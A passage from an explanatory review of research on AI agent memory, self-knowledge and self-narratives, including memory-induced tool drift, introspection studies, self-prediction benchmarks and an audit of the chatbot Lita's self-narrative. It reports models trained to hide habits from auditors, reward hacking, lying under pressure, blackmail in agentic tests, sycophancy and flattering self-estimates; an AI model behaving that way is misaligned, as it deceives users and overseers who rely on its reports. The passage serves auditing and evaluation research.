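Here $\tau$ is a run and $d$ is the share of actions that differ between two runs. The second term compares two runs with the same memory, which accounts for the variation that occurs anyway. If runs with and without a lesson differ in 35% of their actions, and repeated runs with the lesson differ in 20%, then $F$ is 0.15. An engineer could calculate $F$ whether or not either run succeeds.

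Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, measured how memories solely about a user's private life affect an agent's work on professional tasks. Each task required a tool call, a structured command with settings the agent has to choose. In one scenario, the agent has to merge a large product catalogue, and its memory says that the user likes to skim novels. The memory is irrelevant to the task, but it can lead the agent to set the validation mode to "quick" instead of "comprehensive". The merge still runs, so a test that checks only whether the agent called the right tool would miss the change.

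For each scenario, Dabas and colleagues measured the share of critical settings that were worse with memory than without it. Across eight models, memories that expressed a trait such as impatience or thrift worsened between 38% and 83% of these settings. Neutral memories of the same length and form worsened 5% to 12%. The neutral memories serve as a control, so the difference must come from the content. Activations inside Llama-3.3-70B support this conclusion, because the trait memories shifted them in the same direction as explicit instructions to favour speed or low cost.

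These rates don't show how often the problem occurs in practice, because Dabas and colleagues had a model rewrite each scenario up to four times to produce the largest possible shift in GPT-5.2. Some memories also shared words with the tool's settings. When they swapped in memories from other scenarios to remove this overlap, 85% of the effect remained in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% in GPT-5.4.

Short condensed texts can therefore strongly influence an agent, at least where it has a free choice. A web task often has one correct route, which a capable model may find without advice. But when several values of a tool setting would work, a remark about the user may be enough to determine which one the agent chooses. Notes from harmless chores had a similar influence in the tests by Liang and colleagues. Someone who reads that a user skims novels has no reason to expect the agent to check a catalogue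 carelessly, so reading a memory is a poor substitute for testing it.

### Choosing memories by their effect

If engineers can measure a memory's effect, a system could use that measurement to decide which memories to retrieve. MemRL's scores do not isolate this effect, because a memory retrieved during easy tasks earns a high score even if it contributes nothing.

Srivastava (2026), in *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, adds the missing comparison. The system answers each question without memory, with one candidate memory, and with an altered version of that memory. It then computes

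$$\text{utility} = s_{\text{with}} - s_{\text{no}}, \qquad \text{stability} = s_{\text{with}} - s_{\text{altered}}$$

where $s$ is the score of each answer. It selects a memory if its utility is above zero and its stability is at least zero. Despite the name, stability is high when altering the memory ruins its benefit, so it works as a check that the content matters. For useful memories, the average utility was 0.307 and the average stability only 0.027. The altered versions helped almost as much as the originals, much as scrambled lessons did in ReasoningBank, though the alterations may have been mild.

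On 87 questions based on LoCoMo, the method scored 0.846 and selected none of the benchmark's 54 harmful memories. Similarity search selected about 53 of them and still scored 0.839, another case where a large difference in what the agent read barely changed the score. The system had access to labels that marked memories as harmful, which makes its perfect rejection less impressive. Behnam and Wang object that it also scored its trial answers against the correct answer, which no deployed agent has. Srivastava acknowledges the use of labels and says that a deployed version would have to predict them.

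Behnam and Wang's own method reserves some places in the prompt for randomly chosen memories, so it can also test memories that a search never finds. In one of their examples, each of 90 prompts has two random places, so every memory in a pool of 32 appears five or six times. For each memory, the system then subtracts the average score without it from the average score with it. Because the memories are chosen at random, none of them is systematically paired with easier questions.

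The score measures how often the method ranks a memory needed to answer a question above one that isn't, and guessing gives 0.5. On LongMemEval, randomly removing memories from the store scored 0.54 and random retrieval scored 0.66. Random retrieval's whole advantage came from memories that the search rarely or never found. But the pool in these experiments included the memories relevant to the questions, and three practical rules for filling the pool selected almost none of them. Random records also take up room that better ones could use, which can make some answers worse.

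Even accurate measurements of past effects didn't show which memories to keep. On LoCoMo, Behnam and Wang's ranking reached 0.78 when they estimated a memory's effect separately for each question, and 0.58 when they averaged over questions. Most of the needed memories mattered for only one question in thirty, and no way of combining past effects predicted a memory's value for new questions with a correlation above 0.10. Similarly, evidence that the `--serial` record usually helps doesn't show that it caused what the agent did last Tuesday. To establish that, an engineer would have to rerun the task with and without the record, starting from the same code.

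## Whether a behavioural record improves a model's self-knowledge

Asking an agent why it did something, or what it usually does, is much faster than rerunning a task with and without a record. But the answer could come from a note in the agent's memory store, from general knowledge of how AI systems behave, or from some access to its own workings, and it may sound the same in each case.

### When a self-description counts as introspection

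Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four criteria that a model's description of its internal state must meet to count as introspective:

1. Accuracy: the description is correct.
2. Grounding: the description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have produced a different description.
3. Internality: this influence runs inside the network, and the model doesn't infer the state from text it has already produced.
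4. Metacognitive representation: the model registers the state internally, before or while describing it, and doesn't just blurt it out.

A model that correctly describes itself as a transformer may only be repeating what it learned in training, without examining its architecture. If so, it fails the grounding criterion. A model fails the internality criterion if it notices its own strange replies earlier in a conversation and concludes from them that someone has tricked it into ignoring its rules. For the fourth criterion, Lindsey imagines stimulating a model so that it tends to say "love". When asked for its thoughts, the model might begin "I am thinking about" and then produce "love" without having recognised anything.

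Internality matters most for stored experience. If the coding agent searches its saved runs and reports that it usually runs the tests with `--serial`, it is right, but it learned this the way an engineer would, by reading the files. A record can therefore make a model's self-descriptions more accurate without making the model introspective.

Lindsey tested grounding by changing a model's internal state directly. In one example, Lindsey recorded the model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it processes text, for a prompt in capital letters and subtracted the activations for a control prompt. Lindsey then added the difference to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 answered that it did and connected the thought with loudness or shouting. It detected the thought before the injection had affected any visible text,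 so it couldn't have inferred the thought from its own words.

Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and warns that other details in the replies may be invented. The evidence for the fourth criterion is only indirect. A model might also detect a passing state, such as a thought about shouting, without being able to estimate accurately a habit, such as how often it gives in to a mistaken user.

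### Reporting habits learned in training

Models can sometimes describe a habit without any record of it. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), Song, Mahowald and Hu describe how Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code, after which the models could say that their code was insecure.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) traces how this ability develops during training. The researchers taught Qwen3-32B to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters. For example, a character choosing between hotels might care a lot about noise and little about room size. The researchers assigned each character random weights for five such attributes and trained the model on the resulting choices, without stating the weights. They then asked the model, in a separate context window, how heavily it had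 weighted each attribute.

At checkpoint 1,000, the weights implied by the model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but only at 0.25 with the weights it reported. By checkpoint 3,000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. The model had become good at reporting its preferences without being trained to do so. Under the same training, Qwen models with 14 billion parameters or fewer learned to choose well but didn't learn to report their preferences accurately.

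Atkinson and colleagues tested for grounding by building 32 pairs of models. The models in each pair made similar choices, but only one reported its preferences accurately. The researchers estimated how much each part of a model's adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting, then compared the two patterns. The average similarity was 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones, which suggests that accurate reporters use more of the same adapter parts for both tasks.

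The scores overlap too much to be used to certify an individual model. All the accurate reporters were also built on the later checkpoint and all the inaccurate ones on the earlier one, so the extra training could account for some of the difference. Atkinson and colleagues add that an accurate reporter with low similarity may be a "correct confabulator", a model whose account is right but doesn't come from the process it describes.

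Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, train models to report their habits. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama-3.3-70B, each with a known habit, such as adding errors when someone asks it to fix spelling. They then trained one more LoRA adapter, $A$, across these copies to reduce

$$L(A) = -\log p_{M + \Delta_i + A}(y_i \mid x)$$

where $M$ is the original model, $\Delta_i$ is the fixed weight change that gives copy $i$ its habit, $x$ is a general question about unusual behaviour, and $y_i$ is a correct description of the habit. The same adapter serves every copy and the question is general, so the adapter has to help the model draw the description from $\Delta_i$. A second stage of training favoured accurate descriptions over invented ones.

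The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden habits and training that discourages disclosing them. An investigating agent using the adapter identified the habit 59% of the time, compared with 53% with the next-best tool. The agent could submit ten guesses and needed only one to be right. Without the agent, the adapter led 50 of the 56 models to describe their habit correctly at least once.

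The adapter was less successful with a model trained to exploit many biases in a system that scores answers. With the adapter, the model revealed 16 of 52 behaviours, compared with 2 without it, but never said it was trying to get high scores. The adapter also gives many false alarms, because models often report the habits used to train it even when they don't have them. A confession obtained this way is therefore a lead for an auditor to check.

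Even very small adapters worked to some extent, which Shenoy and colleagues take as a sign that the information was already available in the model. But they don't claim that the method produces introspection in the strict sense. The reports come from a modified model, so they are weak evidence about what the original could report about itself.

A model may also describe itself correctly because it resembles other models. Song and colleagues asked 21 open models to judge which of two sentences was better English, and compared their answers with the probabilities they assigned to the sentences. If models had privileged access to their own knowledge, their answers should have matched their own probabilities better than those of a near-identical model, such as one trained from a different random starting point. They found no evidence of this for grammar, or in a second experiment on word prediction.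 They didn't fine-tune the models, so training might still create such access.

### Predicting behaviour from a description or a record

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models can predict their own behaviour, and whether reading a record of that behaviour helps. They tested six small to mid-sized models, as well as Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each of these three with and without reasoning, for twelve entries in total. They used nine behavioural evaluations, each divided into conditions. For every condition, they measured how often the model showed a particular behaviour and asked it to predict that rate.

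In the sycophancy evaluation, each condition is a subject from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. After the model answers a question, the user insists that another option is right. The rate for a subject is the share of initially correct answers that the model then abandons. The researchers compare the predicted rates $\hat{y}_i$ with the measured rates $y_i$ by their correlation,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (\hat{y}_i - \bar{\hat{y}})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat{y}_i - \bar{\hat{y}})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

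where the bars stand for averages over subjects.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model abandons 10% of its correct answers in astronomy, 20% in geography, 40% in law and 50% in philosophy, but predicts rates of 5%, 15%, 10% and 30%. The measured rates differ from their average by −20, −10, 10 and 20 percentage points, and the predictions differ from their average by −10, 0, −5 and 15. The products of these paired differences add up to 450, and the squared differences add up to 1000 for the measured rates and 350 for the predictions, so the correlation is $r = 450/\sqrt{350 \times 1000} \approx 0.76$. Every prediction is too low, but the correlation is high because the predictions tend to be higher in subjects where the model abandons more of its correct answers.

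In the experiment, Llama-3.3-70B predicted 0% for every subject. Correlation is undefined for a constant prediction, and Blandfort and Pawar score it as zero. When Llama saw the exact questions, the correlation rose to +0.20. Averaging other models' measured rates, without asking Llama anything, gave +0.37.

In the version with a record, the model is given its own measured rates for some conditions before it predicts its rates for others. For sycophancy, it might be shown that it abandoned 40% of its correct answers in law, and then predict its rate in medicine. An outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, makes the same predictions from the same rates and is also told which model produced them. The table gives the correlations on held-out conditions.

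| Evaluation | What the rate measures | No record | Own record | Analyst with that record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscrimEval | Change in favourable decisions when an applicant's demographics change | −0.11 | −0.16 | −0.04 |
| PropensityBench | Use of a forbidden tool under pressure | 0.00 | +0.20 | +0.35 |
| Capability | Correct answers to exam questions | +0.06 | +0.10 | +0.19 |
| Sycophancy | Correct answers abandoned when the user disagrees | +0.03 | +0.38 | +0.37 |
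| Reward hacking | Wrong answers chosen because they earn more points | +0.02 | +0.44 | +0.48 |
| τ² policy | Forbidden changes to airline bookings | +0.01 | +0.15 | −0.12 |
| τ² transfer | Customers handed over to a human | +0.08 | +0.01 | +0.22 |
| MASK | Lies told under pressure | +0.08 | +0.21 | +0.66 |
| Agentic misalignment | Blackmail, leaks or letting someone die | +0.19 | – | – |
| Average | | +0.04 | +0.19 | +0.28 |

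The averages of +0.19 and +0.28 cover eight evaluations, because there was no record for agentic misalignment. On those eight, reading the record raised the average correlation by 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.23), but the predictions remained poor. Individual entries in the table are uncertain because each model had only 7 to 33 test conditions per evaluation.

### Who reads the record best

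Given the same record, the analyst did better than the models by 0.10 on average, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.19. Much of this lead came from MASK, and almost none from sycophancy. The analyst may also be better than some of the models at spotting patterns in numbers, so a model could have special insight into its own record and still do worse than the analyst.

Blandfort and Pawar ran a better-controlled test on the six smaller models. Each model read its own record and those of the other five, and predicted the behaviour of the model each record described. Across five evaluations, the average correlation was +0.24 when models read their own records and +0.25 when they read another model's. When each reader's results on its own record were compared only with its results on the other records, the average gain from reading its own was zero.

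The record therefore contained useful information, but being its subject gave a model no advantage in reading it. Most models still answered questions about themselves better with the record than without it. That improvement is not evidence of self-access, however, and a developer who has the record could give it to another model to answer the questions instead.

### Models in general and this model in particular

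The other controls suggest that models mostly describe AI assistants in general when asked about themselves. In one, the researchers asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of the model itself. In another, they averaged what other models said about themselves and used that to predict the target model's behaviour. The table gives average correlations with that behaviour.

| What the answering models read | Target model asked about itself | Target model asked about AI agents in general | Other models asked about themselves |
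|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 |

A model that reads the exact questions can predict behaviour moderately well, but asking it about itself does not improve the predictions. (The +0.28 in this table comes from a different experiment than the analyst's identical score with the record.) The average of other models' measured behaviour was a better predictor, at +0.53. A developer who can't test a new model in some situation may therefore learn more from tests of similar models than from asking the new one.

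These comparisons would mean little if all models behaved alike, because there would be nothing particular to know about each of them. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of behaviour that is specific to a model as

$$1 - (r_{\text{pool}}/c)^2$$

where $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the correlation between its rates and the average of other models' rates, and $c$ is the highest correlation that noise in the measurements allows. If $r_{\text{pool}}$ is 0.6 and $c$ is 0.9, the share is about 56%. The estimates range from about 4% on Capability, where models find the same subjects hard, to about 97% on τ² policy. Failing to find self-knowledge is therefore uninformative on Capability and more telling on τ² policy, though a long exchange with a customer is also harder to forecast.

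Models gave more flattering answers when asked about themselves. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description estimated their own rates to be 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general. When models were given the exact questions, the difference was 9 points. The researchers added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is exploratory.

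The study did not detect any advantage for larger models in predicting their own behaviour. When given only a description, they scored 0.02 higher than the smaller models on four evaluations, but the interval of −0.12 to 0.17 is also consistent with a modest improvement. Some of the larger models also behaved so well on the agentic tests that there was no variation to predict.

### From measured rates to stored episodes

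The record in this study consisted of measured rates, not transcripts or accounts the model had written of itself, so the study bears only indirectly on a store of episodes. The researchers had already chosen which behaviours to count, run every condition many times and scored the results. An agent with a store of past runs would have to do much of this itself.

Suppose the coding agent has completed 60 tasks and skipped the tests in nine of them, or 15%. A table of rates would give it this figure directly. If the software instead retrieved five of the 60 runs at random, there would be a 43% chance that none of them included a skipped test. An ordinary search favours runs that resemble the question rather than sampling at random, and a condensed memory may leave out the skipped test. Even with the right runs in its prompt, the agent might make little use of them, which is the problem of experience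 faithfulness.

Software can fix the sampling problem by counting events across the whole store, provided that somebody has defined what counts as skipping a test. The store could then supply rates much like those in the study and would also keep the episodes they were calculated from.

Episodes also contain information that rates leave out. They might show that the agent skipped the tests only when a user mentioned a deadline, which would help predict what it will do under the next deadline. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a system with retrieval over its behavioural record could describe itself accurately without introspection. Their results make this plausible, but they tested only tables of rates. An experiment on stored episodes would need the same control, in which other models make the same predictions from the same store.

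### Training a model on its own record

Training could instead put the record into the weights. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned each of four models on its own measured behaviour, using yes-or-no questions about whether the model agrees with a statement or would do something. Each training example showed several questions of one kind and asked how many out of 100 such questions the model would answer "yes" to. The correct reply was the model's measured rate, such as 83.

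The researchers then tested predictions of what they call the acquiescence gap, which is how much more often a model endorses a behaviour when doing so means answering "yes" than when it means answering "no". If a model endorses a behaviour 70% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second, the gap is 20 percentage points. The gap varies more between models than the plain rate of agreement, so predicting it is a better test of what a model knows about itself.

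The training also changed how the models behaved, so Blandfort and Pawar measured the behaviour again afterward and compared the predictions with both the old and the new gaps. The first three columns of figures are correlations on 40 question categories left out of training, and the last is the size of the change in behaviour.

| Model | Before training, own gap | After training, new gap | After training, old gap | Change in the gap |
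|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

All four models became better at predicting their own behaviour. But Qwen's predictions fit its old behaviour better than its new behaviour, so it was partly describing itself as it was before training. Blandfort and Pawar say the same of Llama, whose behaviour changed most, but in their figures Llama's predictions fit its new behaviour much better than its old.

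A developer could measure the changed behaviour and retrain the model, but that might change the behaviour again. The researchers call this a fixed-point problem, because the process settles only when training on the record no longer changes the behaviour it describes. Gemma came close to a fixed point after one round because its behaviour hardly changed.

The new self-knowledge was also narrow, and no model improved on every behaviour tested. Gemma's predictions of its own demographic bias improved by 0.41. Predictions based on other models' average behaviour also improved, by 0.12, because training had made Gemma more typical, so about 0.29 of the gain is specific to Gemma. On sycophancy, Gemma's self-predictions got worse, falling from −0.11 to −0.34.

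Another form of training taught models to predict features of a single reply, such as its second word. Llama's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the average correlation for predicting its general behaviour only rose from +0.18 to +0.19. Blandfort and Pawar suggest this may be because the network already represents features of a reply while producing it, so training only has to connect them to a report. No single pass through the network represents a rate across many situations, so on this explanation training can only add that rate as a separate fact.

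The results from Atkinson and colleagues and from Shenoy and colleagues seem to conflict with this explanation, because their models reported preferences and habits that also span many situations. But those were mostly strong traits that fine-tuning had just installed, while Blandfort and Pawar mainly asked about differences of degree in a model's ordinary behaviour. It may be easier for a model to report accurately that it writes insecure code than to report whether it gives in more often in law or in philosophy.

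*Memoirs of a Learning Machine* (Drake, 2026) proposes training long-lived agents on a richer, chronological record of their observations, actions, internal states, outcomes, memories and earlier self-models. Drake hypothesises that this "autobiographical self-training" could improve an agent's model of itself. The position paper sets out how to test the idea, with measures that include self-prediction and the sense of continuity over time. Any such test would have to measure the agent's behaviour again after training and compare the agent's predictions with those of another model trained on the same autobiography.

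## Checking a system's first-person narrative against its logs

Some agents store a written account of themselves, called a self-narrative, and reread it before they answer. It might contain a line such as "I have learned to listen before giving advice." A self-narrative contains only what the model wrote when the software prompted it to describe itself, though it can easily be mistaken for a record of experience. Blandfort and Pawar, by contrast, gave models measured rates.

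### How a stored claim gets repeated

Suppose a chatbot talks with someone about rain, and the software then asks the model what it noticed about itself. The model writes "I am sensitive to sound", and the software saves the sentence and includes it in the next day's prompt. The model now mentions sounds more often, because its prompt describes a character who would. When the software asks again, the model writes another entry about sound. The two saved entries agree, but the second depends on the first.

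How much a repetition is worth as evidence depends on the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{repeat} \mid \text{claim true},\, c \text{ in prompt})}{P(\text{repeat} \mid \text{claim false},\, c \text{ in prompt})}$$

where $c$ is the earlier entry. With invented figures, suppose that without $c$ in its prompt the model would write the claim 60% of the time if it were true and 20% if it were false. The ratio is then 3, which is worth something. If $c$ in the prompt raises these figures to 90% and 85%, the ratio is about 1.06, and the repetition is worth almost nothing.

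*Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) measured such repetition in old logs of Reflexion, in which GPT-3.5-turbo attempted ALFWorld's household tasks. After each failed attempt, the model wrote a reflection and read it before trying again. In 16 of the 50 tasks that needed any reflection, at least half of the later reflections nearly duplicated an earlier one. None of the 121 reflections on those 16 tasks named the right object. One task was to put a cooled mug in a coffee machine. All 14 reflections were about a tomato and a microwave, although the simulation restated the correct task before every attempt.

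When the researchers wiped the memory before each attempt, the agent solved two of the 16 tasks on its first try. With its reflections in memory, it had needed seven attempts for one and eight for the other. It failed the other 14 tasks even without memory. The paper gives conflicting accounts of how those 14 had gone with memory, so the harm from the reflections is clear in only two cases.

Dixit and colleagues then had software extract the failed actions from each run and put them in the reflection prompt. The share of reflections naming the right object rose to 86%, though the new prompt also restated the task, which probably explains much of the rise. The agent still solved only three of the 16 tasks. GPT-4o-mini named the right object every time without this help, so an error this basic may be rare in current models.

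These reflections were about tasks, but a claim about the self can circulate in the same way. *KEEPER* (2026) calls the survival of false claims through repeated rewriting "self-consistency bias". It distinguishes false claims that persist from those that return after a correction and those that drop out uncorrected. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) studies agents that score their own memories and choose which to reuse partly by those scores. It audits the scores with a separate verifier that the agent's memory system never uses. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) points out that the loop isn't inevitable, because maintenance of the store can also target entries derived from a bad one.

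A system's self-description can change without a matching change in its behaviour. In *MicroVerse* (2026), simulated agents revise their own identity profiles, and 27 of the 111 moral boundaries they added in a pilot concerned self-deception. The paper cautions that these edits alone don't show that the agents' behaviour changed. *Layered Mutability* (2026) reports a small experiment in which an agent built up memories under a self-description that favoured quick, decisive answers. When the experimenter restored the original, careful self-description but kept the memories, the answers did not return to baseline, so someone reading only the restored description would have overestimated how careful the agent was.

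### The chatbot called Lita

Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, checked a self-narrative against the system's own logs and code. They had built Lita, a chatbot with the persona of a child in the upper years of primary school, which starts conversations on the workplace chat service Slack. It ran on an open-weight Qwen model, in Japanese. Besides the last 20 turns of conversation, Lita had three layers of memory:

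- Long-term memory held up to 100 facts per user.
- The user model held observations about each user's habits, with at most three in each of four categories.
- The self-narrative held up to 50 first-person entries about what Lita had noticed about itself, under the headings self, relationship, values and growth.

Entries in the user model and the self-narrative started with a confidence of 0.3. The software was supposed to raise an entry's confidence by 0.1 when a new entry matched it, instead of storing a duplicate, and lower it by 0.15 when a new entry contradicted it. An entry counted as settled at 0.7, after four matches. Every prompt included the eight self-narrative entries with the highest confidence. This design has the weakness described above, because the model could produce a match by repeating an entry it had just read.

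Nine colleagues of the researchers, all IT consultants, used Lita for about 32 days in spring 2026 and then filled in an anonymous questionnaire. The logs contain ten accounts because the first author also had a pilot account.

### The audit and its verdicts

The audit needs the system's self-description, its users' judgements of that description, the write logs and the source code. The auditors first turn the self-description into statements that people can rate. For each statement, they decide what evidence would establish it and where to find it. They then compare the statement with the ratings, logs and code, and judge it supported, contradicted or unresolved. If they find that a mechanism never ran, they can also replay the logs to estimate what it would have done.

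The first step, drafting statements from the narrative, can distort what is being tested. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted seven statements from Lita's self-narrative, and the first author revised them. One was that Lita "feels itself changing and growing through conversations with everyone". This statement combined 33 entries in the store, each describing some small change, into one large claim about growth. The store did not contain the sentence itself.

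Participants agreed with the four statements about style 72% of the time and with the three about relationships 22% of the time. All nine chose a stylistic statement as the most representative of Lita, and eight chose a relational one as the least representative. When asked to describe Lita in a word, one participant said "a passer-by" and another said "a drifting ghost".

The table compares the records with some of these statements and with two items from the questionnaire's memory scale. Ratings are averages, where 0% is the bottom of the scale and 100% is the top.

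| Statement | Rating | Logs and code | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is sensitive to sound | 72.2% | Sound words in 18.2% of the messages Lita initiated and 3.5% of participants' messages | Supported |
| Finds meaning in small everyday events | 80.6% | Not audited | Unresolved |
| Remembered past conversations | 66.7% | All 253 facts kept, 39 retrieved more than once | Supported |
| Understood my interests | 50.0% | 106 of 402 observations kept, confidence never raised | Designed accumulation contradicted; understanding by other routes unresolved |
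| Changes through conversations with everyone | 1 of 9 agreed | No entries ever merged, weekly summary never ran | Designed consolidation contradicted; change by other routes unresolved |

The result for sound is less clear than it looks from the percentages, because Lita's messages were more than twice as long as the participants' and so each had more chances to include a sound word. After adjustment for length, Lita's rate of sensory words in general was about twice the participants'. It is also unclear why Lita talked about sound. Its self-narrative was full of sensory language and fed into its prompts, so the narrative may have helped produce the behaviour that confirmed it.

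### A test that could never succeed

To decide whether two entries matched, the software split each one at the spaces and required at least three words in common. "I notice small sounds" and "I notice quiet sounds" would match. But the entries were in Japanese, which doesn't put spaces between words, so the software treated each entry as one long word, and no two entries could have three in common. The software found no shared words in any of the 1,225 pairs in the final self-narrative.

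Every entry in both layers therefore kept its initial confidence of 0.3. The self-narrative was supposed to discard its least established entry when full, but because all entries were tied, it discarded the oldest. For the same reason, each prompt included the eight oldest remaining entries instead of the eight best supported. The code also never called the routine meant to condense the narrative every week.

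The user model discarded 73.6% of its observations. The most talkative participant kept 12 of 61, and the least talkative kept 10 of 15. The store's small size also contributed. Ten accounts with 12 places each hold 120 observations, so even a working test would have had to merge or discard 282 of the 402.

None of this was obvious from talking to Lita, which kept writing entries and chatting fluently. Participants could list what Lita had stored about them at any time, but the list didn't include what the software had discarded. While preparing the questionnaire, the first author checked the seven statements against a fresh copy of the self-narrative but didn't find the defect, which was uncovered about four months later in an audit using the write logs.

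Ikeda and Ishikawa conclude that users can check a claim when the evidence is in the agent's behaviour or in themselves. When the evidence is in the system's internal processes, users notice individual successes and failures, and they credit a system that recalls a few facts well with processes that never ran. They present this as one reading of the results. Participants may instead have rejected the relational statements because they barely knew Lita, since seven of the nine had sessions of under five minutes.

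### What a working test would have done

The researchers replayed all 184 self-narrative entries in order and used GPT-4o to decide which matched. Only one entry merged when a match required the same specific realisation. When a match required only that the new entry add nothing about Lita's character, 47 merged (25.5%) and two entries became settled. Lita had written about a washing machine, frozen dumplings and soba broth, which can all illustrate the same trait even though the events differ. Ikeda and Ishikawa therefore suggest, as a hypothesis, that such systems should compare what entries imply about the agent instead of the events they describe.

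To check the judge, two members of the research team independently labelled 100 pairs under the same instructions. On whether the second entry was redundant, they agreed on 58 pairs, which sounds tolerable until one allows for chance. Cohen's kappa does this with

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. One person called 36% of the pairs redundant and the other 24%, so $p_e = 0.36 \times 0.24 + 0.64 \times 0.76 \approx 0.573$. This gives $\kappa = (0.58 - 0.573)/(1 - 0.573) \approx 0.02$, hardly better than if they had labelled the pairs at random.

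There was therefore no stable human standard for judging GPT-4o. Correcting its errors using the pairs on which both people agreed gives a median merge rate of 37.5%, while using one person's judgments alone gives 52.2% or 63.0%, depending on the person. The language of the instructions also affected the results. On the same 398 pairs, GPT-4o judged 5.8% redundant when instructed in Japanese and 0.3% when instructed in English.

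The replay suggests that Lita's entries overlapped, but it can't measure how much. It also uses the original entries, although a working test would have changed Lita's prompts and therefore its later entries. Even a perfect test would have measured only how often Lita repeated itself, not whether Lita had changed.

The study had nine participants, all colleagues of the researchers, and tested one system in one language with no comparison group. Because the questionnaire was anonymous, nobody could check whether the people whose data Lita lost were also the ones who felt least understood. The software defect explains why Lita's memories never accumulated, but it doesn't show that self-narratives in general are false. Lita's designers had asked it to write about growth, which is why its entries described it as growing. Nearly all the entries also opened with one of two stock phrases. The researchers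 first took these for a habit of the model, then found them among the examples in their own prompt.

### Designs that keep the evidence attached

Ikeda and Ishikawa had to assemble their evidence after the fact. Yang (2026), in *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, proposes building an agent's autobiography from evidence in the first place, using task records, version history, evaluations and feedback from the owner. Each event would have a type, a time, references to evidence, the abilities or goals it affected, a confidence and a rule for how long to keep it. The model could interpret the records, but only protected software could write the authoritative ones. Yang would score the result as

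$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{verified self-claims}}{\text{testable self-claims}}$$

An agent that makes eight correct claims about its name, version and permissions and two false claims about its caution would score 0.8, so the claims people care about need a separate score. The ratio also leaves out claims too vague to test. Yang's paper is a company position paper, and nobody has built or tested the design it describes.

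*Episodic-to-Semantic Consolidation Without Identity Drift* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) presents working code for a narrower design, intended for robots. Fixed rules turn a log of events into facts based on counts. If a robot fails three times to lift a glass cup with 15 newtons of force and succeeds twelve times with 25, the software stores a recommendation of 25 newtons, the number of observations, a confidence value and a pointer to the latest supporting event. These facts are separate from the robot's identity manifest, a list of fields such as its registered capabilities. A hash of the manifest, a short code that changes if any field does, serves as the robot's certificate.

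In tests on synthetic data, the counts were correct, repeated runs gave identical facts, and the hash stayed the same. The facts also cut unproductive grasps from about 498 to 110 per 1,000 decisions, because the planner stopped trying an object on which grasps usually failed. The hash never covered the memories, so it can't show whether behaviour changed, and Qin and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour can drift as facts accumulate. Their design also can't produce a sentence like "I have become more careful". They leave for future work lessons written by a language model, with signed sources and human review.

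*Use and Disuse* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, Hippocam, that writes a first-person narrative of its work. Hippocam repeatedly condenses its history, and when it condenses older material, it separates the story of what it did from the facts and lessons it learned. The software keeps the original messages, which the agent can open one layer at a time. In one case, Hippocam had failed to find an apple and a potato. After finding such objects in later tasks, it came to attribute the earlier failures to the effort of searching. This explanation may well be right, and anyone can check it against the original runs.

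Hippocam is the most tested of these designs. It led or tied on seven of eight measures of memory and learning, though in single runs. On one test of updated facts, removing access to the original messages lowered its accuracy from 41% to 27%. But Zeng and colleagues measured task performance, not whether the narrative was true. The component that tracks the agent's goals is prompted to treat the agent's condensed records as "established fact", so it would accept a mistaken account unless something prompts the agent to open the originals.

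### A worked claim: "I have become more careful with deletions"

Suppose a coding agent's self-narrative contains the sentence "I have become careful." Its terms need to be defined before anyone can test it. "Careful" could mean that, before an irreversible deletion, the agent lists what it will delete, checks that the user authorised the deletion and makes sure a backup exists. "Have become" requires comparing two periods, such as May and June. "I" could refer to the model, its memory or the software around it, any of which may have changed.

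| Evidence | Would support the claim | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Write log | The entry came from particular runs involving deletions | The entry came from an earlier entry, with no new runs behind it |
| Commands in the raw episodes | More checks before deletions of the same kind | The same checks or fewer |
| Permissions and backups | Fewer unauthorised deletions and fewer emergency restores | As many as before, despite more talk of caution |
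| Version history | Same model, instructions and tools in both periods | A new hook forces a confirmation before every deletion |
| Rest of the store | No notes that conflict with it | A note that the user doesn't want to be asked for confirmation |

The counts have to compare like with like. In this invented example, the agent made 100 deletions in each month.

| Deletions | Checked in May | Checked in June |
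|---|---|---|
| User data | 45 of 50 (90%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Temporary files | 15 of 50 (30%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| All | 60 of 100 (60%) | 78 of 100 (78%) |

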